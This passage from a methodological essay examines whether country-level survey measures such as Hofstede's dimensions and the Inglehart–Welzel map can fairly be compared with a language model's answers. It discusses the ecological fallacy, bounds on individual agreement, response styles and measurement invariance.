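The measurement error concerns scores that combine several answers. Hofstede built dimensions of national culture from such scores, including power distance, which is roughly how far a society accepts an unequal distribution of power. He averaged the answers to each question within each country, then looked for questions whose averages rose and fell together across countries. Brewer and Venaik reproduce the correlations for two dimensions at both the individual and country levels. The individual-level correlations are medians from five occupational groups, and the country-level correlations cover 53 countries.

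| Pair of questions | Among individuals | Among country averages |
|---|---|---|
| **Power distance** | | |
| Employees not afraid / own manager autocratic or persuasive | −0.05 | −0.44 |
| Employees not afraid / prefers consultative manager | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Own manager autocratic or persuasive / prefers consultative manager | 0.07 | −0.53 |
| **Uncertainty avoidance** | | |
| Rule orientation / employment stability | 0.14 | 0.58 |
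| Rule orientation / stress | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Employment stability / stress | −0.11 | 0.44 |

For power distance, the average absolute correlation is 0.50 among countries and 0.05 among individuals. Even 0.05 overstates how consistent the individual answers are, because one of the three correlations has the wrong sign. If we reverse the scoring of the question about one's own manager, so that all the country correlations become positive, the individual ones become 0.05, 0.03 and −0.07, which average almost exactly zero.

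A standard formula turns these averages into a measure of internal consistency, or how well a set of questions works as a single scale:

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}$$

Here $k$ is the number of questions and $\bar r$ is the average correlation between them. With three questions, the result is 0.75 for country averages, above the usual minimum of 0.7, but about 0.01 for individuals. An employee who says that colleagues are afraid to disagree with their managers is hardly more likely than anyone else to give the other two answers that go with high power distance in country averages. The total of one employee's answers therefore doesn't measure anything about that employee.

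Brewer and Venaik quote Hofstede as writing that "cultures are not king-size individuals" and that his dimensions distinguish populations rather than people. But the names of the dimensions make it easy to read them as describing people, because "individualism" sounds like a personal trait. One of the articles that Brewer and Venaik examine used national individualism scores to explain how companies in 23 countries paid their chief executives. Its argument was that people in individualistic cultures tend to put their own needs first, which the national scores can't establish. Brewer and Venaik find similar mistakes in Hofstede's own books.

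The gap between levels varies by scale. GLOBE, a later project that surveyed middle managers in many societies, tested how closely answers to its four questions on uncertainty avoidance followed a single dimension. The factor loadings, which measure this, ranged from 0.70 to 0.93 between societies and from 0.37 to 0.58 within them. Two GLOBE researchers called the loadings within societies extremely weak. That seems too harsh, although they are clearly lower. The questions also asked managers to describe their society rather than themselves, so some of the disagreement within a country was about what the country is like.

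Suppose a language model answers Hofstede's questions and gets a power distance score of 40. If we treat the model as a person, the score combines answers that are barely correlated among people. We could instead treat it as a country, and the score would then show where a country with those average answers falls on the scale. But a country's score is useful because average answers to these questions are correlated across countries. We can't assume the same is true across models, especially since GPT was an outlier on two of the dimensions in Atari and colleagues' data.

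Asking the model each question 1,000 times doesn't show whether power distance exists among models. The answers have an average and a spread, as a country's sample does, but they all come from one system. A researcher would need to survey many models and check whether their answers to different questions correlate as country averages do. Galton's problem would also arise, because models from the same company often share training data and methods.

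Tao and colleagues' version of the Inglehart–Welzel map is less exposed to this error because its axes come from individual answers, so a single respondent's position has some meaning. However, Robinson's equation shows that correlations in data pooled from many countries combine patterns within countries with patterns between them, so differences between countries can partly shape an axis. The question of what a single respondent's position means is as pressing for Nguyen and Ahmad's axes, which come from country means alone, as it is for Hofstede's.

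A defender can avoid the measurement error by comparing answers question by question, as Durmus and colleagues and Libovický do. They average many separate comparisons without claiming that the answers form a scale. Someone who wants to keep the dimensions can follow Brewer and Venaik's advice to define them in terms that fit the level they describe and check them against other measures at that level. For a model, this would mean saying that its answers resemble those of countries with low power distance, not that the model itself dislikes hierarchy. Brewer and Venaik themselves conclude that researchers in their own field, management, should avoid Hofstede's and GLOBE's dimensions altogether.

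### What percentages alone allow

We can learn something about individuals from percentages, and sometimes quite a lot. Suppose that 60% of a country's people share a model's answer to one question and 55% share its answer to another. Of every 100 people, 40 disagree with the model on the first question, so at least 15 of the 55 who agree with it on the second must agree on both. At most, all 55 do. The share who agree on both is therefore between 15% and 55%, and we can't narrow that range using the two percentages alone. If the answers were unrelated, the share would be 33%.

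Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis proposed this kind of calculation, the method of bounds, in 1953 as an alternative to correlating group averages. For any number of questions $k$, with shares $p_1$ to $p_k$ agreeing with the model on each, the share who agree on all of them has these limits:

$$\max\left(0,\; p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_k - (k-1)\right) \;\le\; p_{\text{all}} \;\le\; \min\left(p_1, p_2, \dots, p_k\right)$$

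With a third question on which 50% agree, the sum is 1.65. Subtracting 2 gives a negative number, so the lower limit is 0. Between none and half of the population could agree with the model on all three questions. A few other cases show how quickly the limits move apart:

| Share agreeing on each question | Lowest share agreeing on all | Highest share agreeing on all |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 55% | 15% | 55% |
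| 60%, 55%, 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 90%, 80%, 70% | 40% | 70% |
| 80% on each of ten questions | 0% | 80% |
| 95% on each of ten questions | 50% | 95% |

With ten questions, as on the Inglehart–Welzel map, average agreement has to exceed 90% before we can be sure that even one person agrees with the model on everything. A model could give the most popular answer to every question in a country where nobody holds that combination of views.

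Averages can still sometimes usefully limit how many people could hold a given combination of views. In the survey data that Durmus and colleagues used, 42.1% of Russians called sex between unmarried adults acceptable and 83.08% preferred a strong economy to a good democracy. If both figures hold for the same population, at least 25% of Russians accept such sex and prefer a strong economy. At most 17% accept it and prefer democracy, so a model that gave both of those answers would reflect the views of a minority of Russians, and possibly of none.

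Knowing how pairs of answers overlap narrows the range. Suppose that, in the three-question example, 30% of people agree with the model on both the first and second questions, and 35% agree on both the second and third. Both groups belong to the 55% who agree on the second question, so they must overlap by at least 10 percentage points. The share who agree on all three is then between 10% and 30%, instead of 0% and 50%. *Bounds for Cell Entries in Contingency Tables Given Marginal Totals* (2000) works out the theory for larger tables of this kind.

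The same reasoning applies to the question of which residents a model resembles. Let $X$ be the share of people who belong to some group, such as those under 30, and let $T$ be the share of the whole population that agrees with the model. King, Rosen and Tanner (2004), in *Information in Ecological Inference*, give the limits on the share agreeing within the group, $\beta$:

$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{T-(1-X)}{X}\right) \;\le\; \beta \;\le\; \min\left(1,\; \frac{T}{X}\right)$$

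If 60% of the population agrees with the model and 30% is under 30, the share of young people who agree could be anything from 0% to 100%. Among people aged 30 and over, the share could be anything from 43% to 86%. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether the model reflects the views of the young.

Robinson's census table provides a check, because we know the true rates. From the totals alone, we could say only that illiteracy was between 0% and 29.6% among immigrants and between 0% and 4.7% among the native-born. The true rates, 9.9% and 3.1%, are inside those limits, but we can't tell from the limits which group had the higher rate.

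Comparing more places doesn't necessarily show which people hold a view. King describes two voting precincts of equal size. In the first, 40% of voters are women and 40% of voters oppose a proposal; in the second, both figures are 60%. Women appear to oppose the proposal, and it is possible that every woman does and no man does. But the totals would be the same if two-thirds of the men and none of the women opposed it in the first precinct, and all the men and a third of the women opposed it in the second. Overall, 20% of women and 80% of men would then oppose it.

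### King's method and the data that already exist

Ecological inference means estimating facts about individuals when only group totals or averages are available. The standard statistical method before King's came from Leo Goodman in 1953. To see how it works, imagine that a researcher has figures for many regions of a country. In region $i$, a share $X_i$ of residents is under 30 and a share $T_i$ of all residents agrees with the model. The researcher wants to know the share of young people who agree, $a_i$, and the share of older people who agree, $b_i$. These must satisfy:

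$$T_i = X_i\,a_i + (1-X_i)\,b_i$$

That is one equation with two unknowns. Goodman's method fits a straight line to the regions, with $X_i$ on one axis and $T_i$ on the other, and extends it to imaginary regions where everyone is young or everyone is older. This works if the rates of agreement among young and older people don't depend on the region's share of young people. If they do, it can fail badly. King mentions estimates such as 115% of Black voters supporting the Democrats and −4% of foreign-born Americans being illiterate.

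King's 1997 method combines this regression with the bounds. Each region's equation limits $a_i$ and $b_i$ to pairs of values along a line, so the estimates can't leave the possible range. King and colleagues describe a precinct where about 88% of adults were Black and 19% of all adults voted. The bounds alone put turnout among Black adults between 7% and 21%, but didn't narrow turnout among white adults at all. The method uses the pattern across all the other precincts to estimate which point on the line is most likely.

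That last step requires assumptions. In the basic version, the pairs of rates must form a single cluster with a particular bell-shaped distribution. Given the groups' shares of each area, the result in one area must also not help predict the average result in another. The most critical assumption, according to King and colleagues, is that the rates are independent of the groups' shares. For age and agreement with a model, this means young people answer much the same way in regions with many young people as they do elsewhere. University towns might well violate this assumption if living there changes how everyone answers. An extended version of the method can account for measured differences between areas.

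Treating whole countries as the areas would be harder to justify. To estimate how often internet users around the world agree with a model, a researcher would have to assume that these users' answers don't depend on how common internet use is in their country. But internet use is more common in some cultures than in others, and these studies set out to measure differences between cultures.

Even researchers in the method's home field disagree about how far to trust it. King tested it on data where the individual facts were known and found it accurate, though he warns that no method will be accurate every time. *If the Assumption Fits* objects that the bounds are usually too wide to support interesting conclusions, so the results depend heavily on the assumption about how the rates are distributed. Elff et al. (2008), in *Ignoramus Ignorabimus*, make the more general point that researchers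 use the method because they lack individual data, but would need that data to test its assumptions. *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification* takes a more cautious approach, allowing a group's behaviour to vary with its share of the local population and giving a range of possible answers instead of a single estimate.

In *Geography, Statistics, and Ecological Inference*, a reply to reviewers, King recommends adding outside information and says that even a relatively small survey can greatly improve the estimates. Political scientists studying secret ballots or elections from the 1930s may be unable to do this. The World Values Survey's data files contain each respondent's answers to the whole questionnaire, so researchers comparing language models with the survey can count how many people agree with the model on two questions, or on ten, without estimating anything.

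The bounds are still useful when only percentages are available, or when the questions come from different surveys. GlobalOpinionQA combines questions from Pew and the World Values Survey. Nobody in either sample answered both questionnaires, so counting respondents cannot show how many people would agree with a model on both a Pew question and a World Values Survey question.

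## The objection that survey answers are not comparable across countries

Counting the respondents who agree with a model avoids the ecological fallacy, but it assumes that an answer of 8 means the same thing from every respondent. If people in two countries hold the same opinion but give different answers, the error is in the individual responses, so it affects both the count and the country average.

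A bigger sample doesn't remove an error that pushes most of a country's answers the same way, so the average of a million answers is as biased as the average of a thousand. Such errors can come from the translation of a question, habits in using rating scales, the people respondents compare themselves with, or the presence of an interviewer.

### Translation

Leitgöb, Kley and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Comparative Research*, describe a survey question about how proud people were of their country's social security system. Co-author Katharina Meitinger asked respondents in follow-up web questions what they had in mind, and found that the term meant systematically different things in different countries. Two people who are equally proud of their country may give different ratings if one is thinking of pensions and the other of unemployment benefits.

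Survey answers can fail to be comparable even when the translation is correct. People in some cultures understand happiness as an individual achievement, and people in others as connectedness with those around them. Happiness is one of the ten items behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, so Finns and Jordanians may be answering somewhat different questions when asked about it.

Translation can also make a question's wording stronger or weaker without changing its subject. Suppose a language has no neutral equivalent of "never justifiable" and the translator chooses something closer to "unforgivable". Some people who would have chosen 1 on the homosexuality question will hesitate to choose it. If half of the Americans who chose 1 had chosen 3 instead, the American average would have risen by 0.17, about two and a half times its standard error.

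Such effects are hard to measure because the language and the population usually change together. One clue is an unusual pattern in a country's answers that recurs across surveys. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) analysed questions about trust from eleven rounds of the European Social Survey. In France, answers about whether most people try to be fair repeatedly had an unusual relationship to answers to the other two questions about trusting people. The three questions had an internal consistency of less than 0.60 in France, compared with more than 0.76 across all the countries in every round. The French wording could be responsible, but so could French views of fairness, and Bratt doesn't trace the cause.

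### Habits in using the scale

*Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales* (1995) compared how more than 5,000 high school students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States used 57 seven-point scales. The Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint more often than the North Americans. The Americans chose the ends of the scale more often than any other group. The students came from a few cities and suburbs, so the results don't describe whole populations.

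It takes many questions to detect a habit of choosing the ends of a scale. On the homosexuality question, 53% of the Americans and 67% of the Germans chose either 1 or 10, but they may simply have had strong opinions. A preference for the ends across dozens of questions is harder to explain that way.

Some people also tend to agree with whatever they are asked. The European Social Survey includes 21 short descriptions of people with different values, and respondents rate how much each person is like them. Since some of the values conflict, a respondent who claims to resemble nearly everyone is probably agreeing partly out of habit. Strack and Dobewall (2012), in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, estimated how much of the variation in these ratings came from differences in this tendency. The share ranged from 12% in Belgium in 2006 to 32% in Turkey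 in 2008, and it was higher in less developed countries.

These percentages describe differences among people in the same country, not how much the tendency to agree raises the country's average. If everyone in a country agreed too readily and to the same degree, this method would show no variation in agreement, yet the average would still be wrong.

### Identical opinions, different averages

Response styles can change which country appears closest to a model. Imagine two countries where people's true opinions average 7 on a scale from 1 to 10, whose midpoint is 5.5. People in the first country exaggerate, so that each answer is 1.3 times as far from the midpoint as the opinion behind it. People in the second are cautious, and their answers are only 0.7 times as far from it. If $t$ is the true average and $s$ is the stretching factor, the survey records

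$$\text{recorded average} = 5.5 + s\,(t-5.5)$$

A model then answers 6.5, using the scale literally.

| | True average | Recorded average | Model's true distance | Model's recorded distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First country | 7 | 7.45 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Second country | 7 | 6.55 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The model appears nineteen times as far from the first country as from the second, although the two populations agree. If it had answered 8, the distances would have been 0.55 and 1.45, and the first country would have appeared closer. A model will tend to resemble countries whose respondents use the scale as it does, whether they answer cautiously or exaggerate.

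Adding questions doesn't necessarily help, because the same habit produces the same error on each one. Suppose both countries' true average on a second question is 4 and the model answers 4.5. The recorded averages are 3.55 and 4.45, so the model is again 0.95 from the first country and 0.05 from the second.

The effect of a tendency to agree depends on how the researcher scores the answers. If people add half a point to every answer, a scale that subtracts the answers to one set of questions from the answers to an opposing set cancels the error. Most comparisons with models measure a separate distance for each question, so the half point stays in every distance. Comparing whole answer distributions doesn't solve the problem either, because a habit of choosing the ends of the scale changes the share of people who choose each option.

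The stretching in this example is deliberately strong, although it can't affect someone whose true opinion is 10, because the scale goes no higher. The average answer on homosexuality is 7.9 in Germany and 6.5 in the United States. For response style alone to explain this gap, German answers would have to be stretched about 2.4 times as much as American ones, compared with a ratio of less than 1.9 in the example. Response style could explain part of the gap, but it would have to be very strong to explain all of it.

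### Judging oneself by one's compatriots

When people in different countries rate themselves against different standards, comparisons of their answers are distorted. This is the reference-group effect, which *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (Heine, Lehman and colleagues, 2002) explains with the example of height. A man who is 5 feet 9 inches tall may call himself tall in a country where the average man is 5 feet 8, while a man of 5 feet 11 may call himself short where the average is 6 feet. A survey that asked both men how tall they felt would rank the shorter man as taller. When two countries differ more, their standards also differ more, so a survey can hide more of the difference.

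Psychologists commonly assume that East Asians are more collectivist than North Americans, but questionnaires didn't show it. Of 76 published comparisons, 42 went in the expected direction and 34 went the other way, which is about what chance would produce. Yet when Heine and colleagues showed one such questionnaire to 14 academics who specialised in Japan, a majority took the expected view on each of its 23 items.

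In the main experiment, 27 Canadians who had taught in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada rated their own independence and their concern for the group. Each person answered the same questions three times, once with no comparison group, once comparing themselves with "most Japanese" and once comparing themselves with "most North Americans". Canadians were expected to score higher on independence, and Japanese higher on concern for the group.

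| Whom participants compared themselves with | Direction of the contrast | Effect size (eta squared) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody named | As expected, but not statistically significant | 0.03 |
| People from the other country | As expected | 0.31 |
| People from their own country | Reversed | 0.08 |

Eta squared runs from 0 to 1, and naming the other country made the contrast about ten times as large on this measure. The reversal in the last row makes sense for people who have lived abroad, because a Japanese student who has moved to Canada may well feel independent by Japanese standards.

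Naming a nationality could also have prompted people to answer from stereotypes. Heine and colleagues checked this using existing questionnaires from more than 1,700 people that named no comparison group. Canadians of European and Asian descent differed slightly in the expected way, as did Japanese who had and hadn't spent time in the West. But the contrast between Canada and Japan as a whole disappeared, because Canadians scored higher on both independence and concern for the group. A Canadian habit of agreeing might explain the higher scores, but not why the contrast was missing.

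The argument still depends on the specialists being right about Japan. Other psychologists have concluded that the questionnaires are correct and the common view of Japan is out of date. A recent preprint, *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?*, avoids this difficulty by using a fact anyone can check. If people judged their social status only against their compatriots, they wouldn't rate it higher in richer countries. In two large international surveys, self-rated status rose strongly with national wealth.

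That result rules out the extreme version of the effect, in which comparison with compatriots erases every national difference. Heine and colleagues didn't hold that version, and wrote that people also judge themselves by looking inward. National standards could still shrink the differences somewhat and leave a strong correlation with wealth. Status may also be unusually easy to compare across countries, since people can see on television how the rich world lives but have less idea of how often strangers abroad pray. The importance of God is another of the map's ten items, and someone who calls God moderately important in a very devout country might seem devout in Sweden.

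### Answers given to an interviewer

People tend to give more respectable answers when somebody is listening. During the pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in the tenth round of the European Social Survey replaced interviewers with a questionnaire that people completed on their own. Bratt found that expressed trust in those nine countries was much lower than in earlier rounds, and that it recovered in the eleventh round, when the interviewers returned. Countries that had kept their interviewers showed no such drop.

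The countries didn't choose their survey method at random, and different people may have responded when no interviewer visited. But the recovery makes it hard to believe that trust itself collapsed in only those nine countries and then came back.

The World Values Survey also mixes methods, and it surveyed the United States by web and telephone. When a model's answers about homosexuality are closer to the American average than to the average of a country surveyed face to face, some of that difference may come from how people answer in front of an interviewer. The direction of the error isn't obvious, because the socially acceptable answer may differ between countries.

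### Three levels of measurement invariance

Researchers test for some of these problems by asking whether a set of questions works in the same way everywhere. The usual method assumes that the answers reflect an underlying attitude that nobody can observe directly, such as trust. In country $c$, person $i$'s answer to question $j$ is

$$x_{ijc} = \tau_{jc} + \lambda_{jc}\,\theta_i + e_{ijc}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the strength of the person's attitude and $e_{ijc}$ is random error. The loading, $\lambda_{jc}$, is how much the answer rises when the attitude strengthens by one unit. The intercept, $\tau_{jc}$, is the expected answer when the attitude is zero. Measurement invariance has three levels, each including the one before.

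| Level | What has to be the same in every country | What researchers may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which attitude | The structure of the attitudes, but no scores |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How the attitude relates to other things, such as age or education |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Country averages |

In the stretched example, the first country has a loading of 1.3 and an intercept of −1.65, and the second has a loading of 0.7 and an intercept of 1.65. Neither the loadings nor the intercepts match, so the two averages aren't comparable by this definition.

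A researcher with real data, however, doesn't know the true opinions and has to infer the loadings and intercepts from how several questions fit together. This method can't be used on a single question. If an interviewer makes people add half a point to their answer to every trust question, the questions still fit together just as well, and the analysis treats the extra half point as real trust.

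This may be why the test failed in Bratt's study. Bratt used a tolerant version of it, called alignment, which allows small differences between countries and measures the share of loadings and intercepts that fall outside the limits. For social trust, 6.9% fell outside in the tenth round, when the interviewing methods differed, compared with 7.6% in the round before and 11.4% in the round after. For political trust, the figures were 18.3%, 27.1% and 23.0%. By this measure, the tenth round looked the most comparable of the three, although it was actually the least. Passing a test of measurement invariance therefore doesn't guarantee that the answers are comparable, although some methodologists have said that it does.

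### The dispute over the World Values Survey

Failing the test is much more common. Alemán and Woods (2016) applied it to the value scales of the World Values Survey and, according to Wightman and colleagues, found that the scales lacked even configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. This is more serious than a few mismatched intercepts, because it means that in much of the world the questions may not measure the same attitude, in which case there is no common scale for comparing the averages. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, recalls the same problem in an earlier attempt with Hermann Dülmer, when the data departed so far from invariance that the statistical model wouldn't produce a solution.

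Christian Welzel and Ronald Inglehart, after whom the cultural map is named, replied in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2015) that the test was the wrong standard. They argue that a scale should be judged by its links to other facts about societies. Their example is emancipative values, an index of support for personal freedom and equal opportunity. They write that such an index can lack any consistency among individuals and still be strongly related to other variables across countries. In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), a reply to Rudnev, Welzel complains that the usual tests lead scholars to throw out measures with important and powerful connections of this kind.

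Part of the disagreement is about what a scale is. The equation above treats answers as effects of one attitude, so they should correlate with each other. But a scale can also be a total of items that need not correlate. Bratt gives the example of alcohol consumption, which a researcher can measure by adding up units of beer, wine and spirits whether or not beer drinkers also drink wine. If emancipative values are a total of this sort, weak correlations between the questions aren't a fault.

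*Non-Invariance?* (Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues, 2021) adds a mathematical argument. Rating scales have ends, and when a country's average lies near one of them, the answers have little room to vary together. Suppose a survey has two yes-or-no questions, one about divorce and one about contraception. In one country, 50% of people accept divorce and 65% accept contraception, and everyone who accepts divorce also accepts contraception. The correlation between the two answers is 0.73. In another country the shares are 5% and 20%, and again everyone who accepts divorce also accepts contraception, but the correlation is only 0.46. A test based on correlations would find a difference between the countries even if people in both understood the questions in the same way. On this view, a failed test may reflect only the difference in country averages that the survey was designed to measure.

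Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, dispute each step. They say that their opponents give too little theoretical reason for treating values as a total, and that versions of factor analysis designed for ordered categories deal with the problem at the ends of the scale. Their third objection, which seems to me the decisive one for country averages, is that a researcher who validates a scale by its correlation with, say, democracy must already assume that the scores are comparable.

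If a bias happened to be higher in more democratic countries, it would strengthen the correlation and make a bad scale look valid. *The mismeasure of comparability*, a commentary on a later round of the same debate, demonstrates this with simulated data. Mismatched intercepts usually weakened the correlations between country scores and outside measures, but inflated them when the bias ran in the same direction as the attitude. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, reach a similar conclusion from simulations and from the World Values Survey's choice index, which covers attitudes to homosexuality, abortion and divorce. They also concede that invariance tests can mislead researchers when the data violate the tests' assumptions.

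*Against the Mainstream* (2023) defends Welzel's side by restating the argument about the ends of the scale and offering a mathematical proof of it. The argument shows that a failed test is weak evidence of misunderstanding when countries' averages are far apart, but it doesn't show that the averages are right.

In Bratt's trust data, country scores that allowed for differences in loadings and intercepts correlated at 0.983 to 0.999 with plain country averages, so the two were interchangeable for most descriptive purposes. However, the plain averages appeared more precise than they were. In the eleventh round, the margins of error for political trust overlapped in 5.5% of pairs of countries with plain averages and in 10.1% with the adjusted scores. The adjustment also mattered more in some comparisons over time. For political trust in Belgium, the two kinds of score correlated at only 0.786.

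But the correlations were also above 0.99 in the tenth round, when the change in survey method had made the countries incomparable. Both kinds of score came from the same answers, so they contained the same error. The high correlations show that the choice of scoring method made little difference, which eases the concern about loadings and intercepts but not the concern about how interviewers affect the answers.

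### Better results for the European Social Survey's values questions

The 21 descriptions in the European Social Survey have done better than the World Values Survey's scales on comparability across countries. Wightman and colleagues, who used the survey to compare models with Europeans, cite two earlier studies that found stronger cross-national validity and metric invariance. With metric invariance, a researcher can test whether age, for example, has the same relationship with traditional values in Spain and Poland. Metric invariance isn't enough to compare the Spanish and Polish averages, which usually requires scalar invariance.

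Even within Europe, the contrast between growth values, such as understanding people who are different, and protection values, such as wanting respect from others, accounts for much more of the variation in survey answers in some countries than in others. Strack and Dobewall found that it accounted for 22% in Austria in 2002 but only 2% in Turkey in 2008, and for less than 5% in samples from Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Ukraine. An earlier study had described the theory behind the questions as fitting "somewhat less well" in less developed societies, but Strack and Dobewall think "somewhat" understates the problem. Where the contrast accounts for so little of the variation, a country's average position on it gives little information about how its people differ.

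Wightman and colleagues compare answers question by question, so their scores depend on the ratings themselves, including any habit of agreeing, and not on that contrast. A model that rates most of the descriptions as like itself will appear closer to respondents who do the same, whatever their reasons.

### Which comparisons with models are at risk

Distances between a model and countries are the most vulnerable to this objection. A statement such as "the model is 0.5 points from Germany and 1 point from Japan" treats the answers of Germans, Japanese people and the model as readings on one scale. The defence by Welzel and Inglehart doesn't cover distances. Correlations with wealth or democracy can support the order of countries on a dimension, but if every country's score were a point too high, those correlations would stay the same while the model's distance from every country would change.

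Researchers can check whether a country's score is consistent with its laws and institutions, but a language model has no institutions to check against. Invariance tests among human populations also do not show that a model uses the midpoint of a scale as people do, and its use of the scale may change with the format of the prompt.

Rankings require less comparability, because only the order has to be right. But when two countries are almost tied, as Finland and Andorra were for GPT-4o, a slight difference in response style can decide which comes first. For Jordan to rank ahead of Finland, errors in the two countries' positions would have to total at least 3.9 map units, which means response styles and interviewers would have to account for nearly the whole distance between them.

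A bias that follows economic development is more worrying because it could affect the general pattern, not just close calls. Atari and colleagues found that GPT's similarity to a nation rose with the nation's human development, with a correlation of 0.85. Strack and Dobewall found that variation in agreeing fell as development rose, with a correlation of −0.66 across European samples from the same round. If response habits make poorer countries look less like a model, part of the 0.85 could be an artefact. Probably not all of it is, because GPT also resembled people in the Netherlands and Finland most closely in the word-pairing task, which had no rating scale.

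Alemán and Woods's findings also cast doubt on map positions, because they concern the kind of scale that the map uses. If answers to the questions don't correlate well within a country, the formula still produces coordinates for it. Those coordinates summarise ten answers, but the axis labels may not describe what they measure there. The scales have performed better in rich democracies than elsewhere, so "near the Protestant European countries" is a safer reading of the map than "4.10 units from Jordan".

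The objection does not affect claims about how well a model predicts survey answers. If a researcher prompts a model to answer as a Jordanian and wants to know how well it predicts what Jordanians tell the World Values Survey, the target is the recorded answers, including the effects of people's answering habits. A model that reproduced an interviewer's effect on those answers would predict them better. The objection applies when the researcher describes the match as agreement between the model's values and the Jordanians'.

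Comparing a model with groups inside a single country also reduces the comparability problem. The respondents usually share a language and an interviewing method, and Heine and colleagues consider rating scales most valid for comparing people who share a standard of comparison. But individuals still have different habits in using the scale. In Turkey, these habits accounted for almost a third of the variation in answers to the values questions, so some apparent disagreement within a country comes from them.

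## How much values differ between countries and within them

A country's average describes its people better when they answer similarly to one another and differently from people elsewhere. Inglehart and Welzel wrote in 2010 that differences between countries dwarf the differences within them. If they were right, treating the average as a description of the people would be only a small error. The between-country share of variation would have to be well above 50% to support their claim, but it is below a third on most subjects researchers have measured.

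### What people disagree about

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three sets of data, each of which measured values differently.

| Questionnaire | Who answered | Countries | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey | Students and teachers | 67 | 41,968 |
| Portrait Values Questionnaire | Representative samples | 19, all European | 42,359 |
| World Values Survey | Representative samples | 62 | 84,887 |

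They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People everywhere largely agreed that autonomy, competence and close relationships were highly important. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, had already described a ranking of values that most nations share, and argued that researchers need to compare each nation with that shared ranking. A value can come first in Finland simply because it comes first nearly everywhere. Liu and colleagues address the same problem by comparing each country with the world average.

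Values can measure a shared culture only if people within a country agree with one another and differ from people elsewhere. Fischer and Schwartz found that only conformity, which includes following rules and behaving properly, seemed a good candidate. They concluded that their results refute strong claims that culture determines values. This supports critics of country averages, although Schwartz's later account of culture avoids the objection because it doesn't require people to share their society's values.

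A small between-country share could also be an artefact of how people answer surveys. If people rate themselves against their compatriots, country averages move closer together and the share comes out too low. Differences in how individuals use the rating scale also lower the share, because they add variation within countries. Fischer and Schwartz ruled out both explanations for their results.

The German social science institute GESIS recommends centring scores from the European Social Survey's version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire to correct for differences in how people use the rating scale. Centring subtracts a person's average rating across all the questions from their rating of each value. Someone who rates conformity 5 and averages 4.5 then gets the same score, 0.5, as someone who rates it 4 and averages 3.5. This corrects for a general habit of agreeing but not for a habit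 of exaggerating, and it doesn't show whom people were comparing themselves with.

The between-country share also depends on the subject. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"*, calculated it for 243 variables from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, using answers from 87,882 people in 59 countries. Twenty judges sorted the questions by subject, and the researchers averaged the shares within each subject.

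| Subject | Average between-country share |
|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% |
| Religion | 26% |
| Migration | 17% |
| Corruption | 17% |
| Economy | 13% |
| Science and technology | 9% |

Fischer and Schwartz had found a similar share, about 25%, for being devout. The importance of family and the qualities people want in children hardly varied between countries.

Three of the ten survey questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map are about homosexuality, abortion and the importance of God. Countries differ most on these subjects, so they are farther apart on this map than they would be on a map of economic opinions. A model's distance from Jordan on the map reflects a real difference, but it overstates how much the two would differ on an average question.

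The between-country share also depends on which countries are included. When Palikot and colleagues added data from the European Values Study, which brought in many more Western countries, the shares across questions correlated at only 0.60 with the original ones. Even a single questionnaire therefore has no single between-country share for "values".

### The 80% figure

Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, combined 558 studies that had used Hofstede's questionnaire or similar ones, and sorted the samples into 32 countries and regions. For each of the four Hofstede dimensions they examined, 16% to 21% of the variation lay between these countries and regions, and about 80% lay within them. They concluded that country is a poor proxy for culture.

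It is tempting to read this as the share of variation among individuals, but each data point was the average of a whole sample. Averaging cancels most of the differences between individuals, so countries ought to account for much more of the variation in sample averages than in people's answers. Suppose that only 5% of the variation among individuals lies between countries, and that every study surveys 100 people drawn at random from a country's population. The between-country share of the sample averages would then be:

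$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95/100} \approx 84\%$$

Taras and colleagues found that only about 20% of the variation in values was between countries, which is low enough that samples from the same country must have differed for reasons other than chance. Some samples were of students and others of managers, and the surveys took place in different decades. The remaining 80% therefore reflects large differences between groups within a country, along with some differences in method. It doesn't measure how much individuals differ, and the researchers call for a study with individual data.

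Estimates from individual answers to Hofstede's questions are lower still. Hofstede put the between-country share at 4.2%, and a later reanalysis put it at 1% to 7%, though everyone in those data worked for IBM.

In the meta-analysis, differences between seven broad occupations accounted for nearly half of the variation in power distance, much more than differences between the 32 countries and regions did. For masculinity, Hofstede's name for valuing assertiveness and success over relationships and quality of life, country accounted for more of the variation (18.5%) than occupation did (12.8%). Taras and colleagues suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may have work values closer to those of a lawyer in Shanghai than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away.

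Taras and colleagues also found that grouping samples by economic freedom or corruption often worked better than grouping them by country. This is weaker evidence against grouping by country than it seems, because everyone in a country at a given time lives under the same level of economic freedom. Such characteristics may explain why countries differ, but unlike occupation, they don't divide people within a country. Taras and colleagues accept national averages for research on nations themselves, such as studies of GDP per person, so their objection is to using the averages for individuals or small groups.

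### What a 20% share means for two people

Suppose that 20% of the variation among individuals lies between countries, which is higher than the figures for economic questions and lower than those for religion. Suppose also that country averages and the answers within each country follow normal distributions, or bell curves.

If the total variance is 1, country averages have a variance of 0.2 and people within a country have a variance of 0.8. The standard deviations are 0.45 and 0.89, so people typically differ from their own country's average by twice as much as that average differs from the world's.

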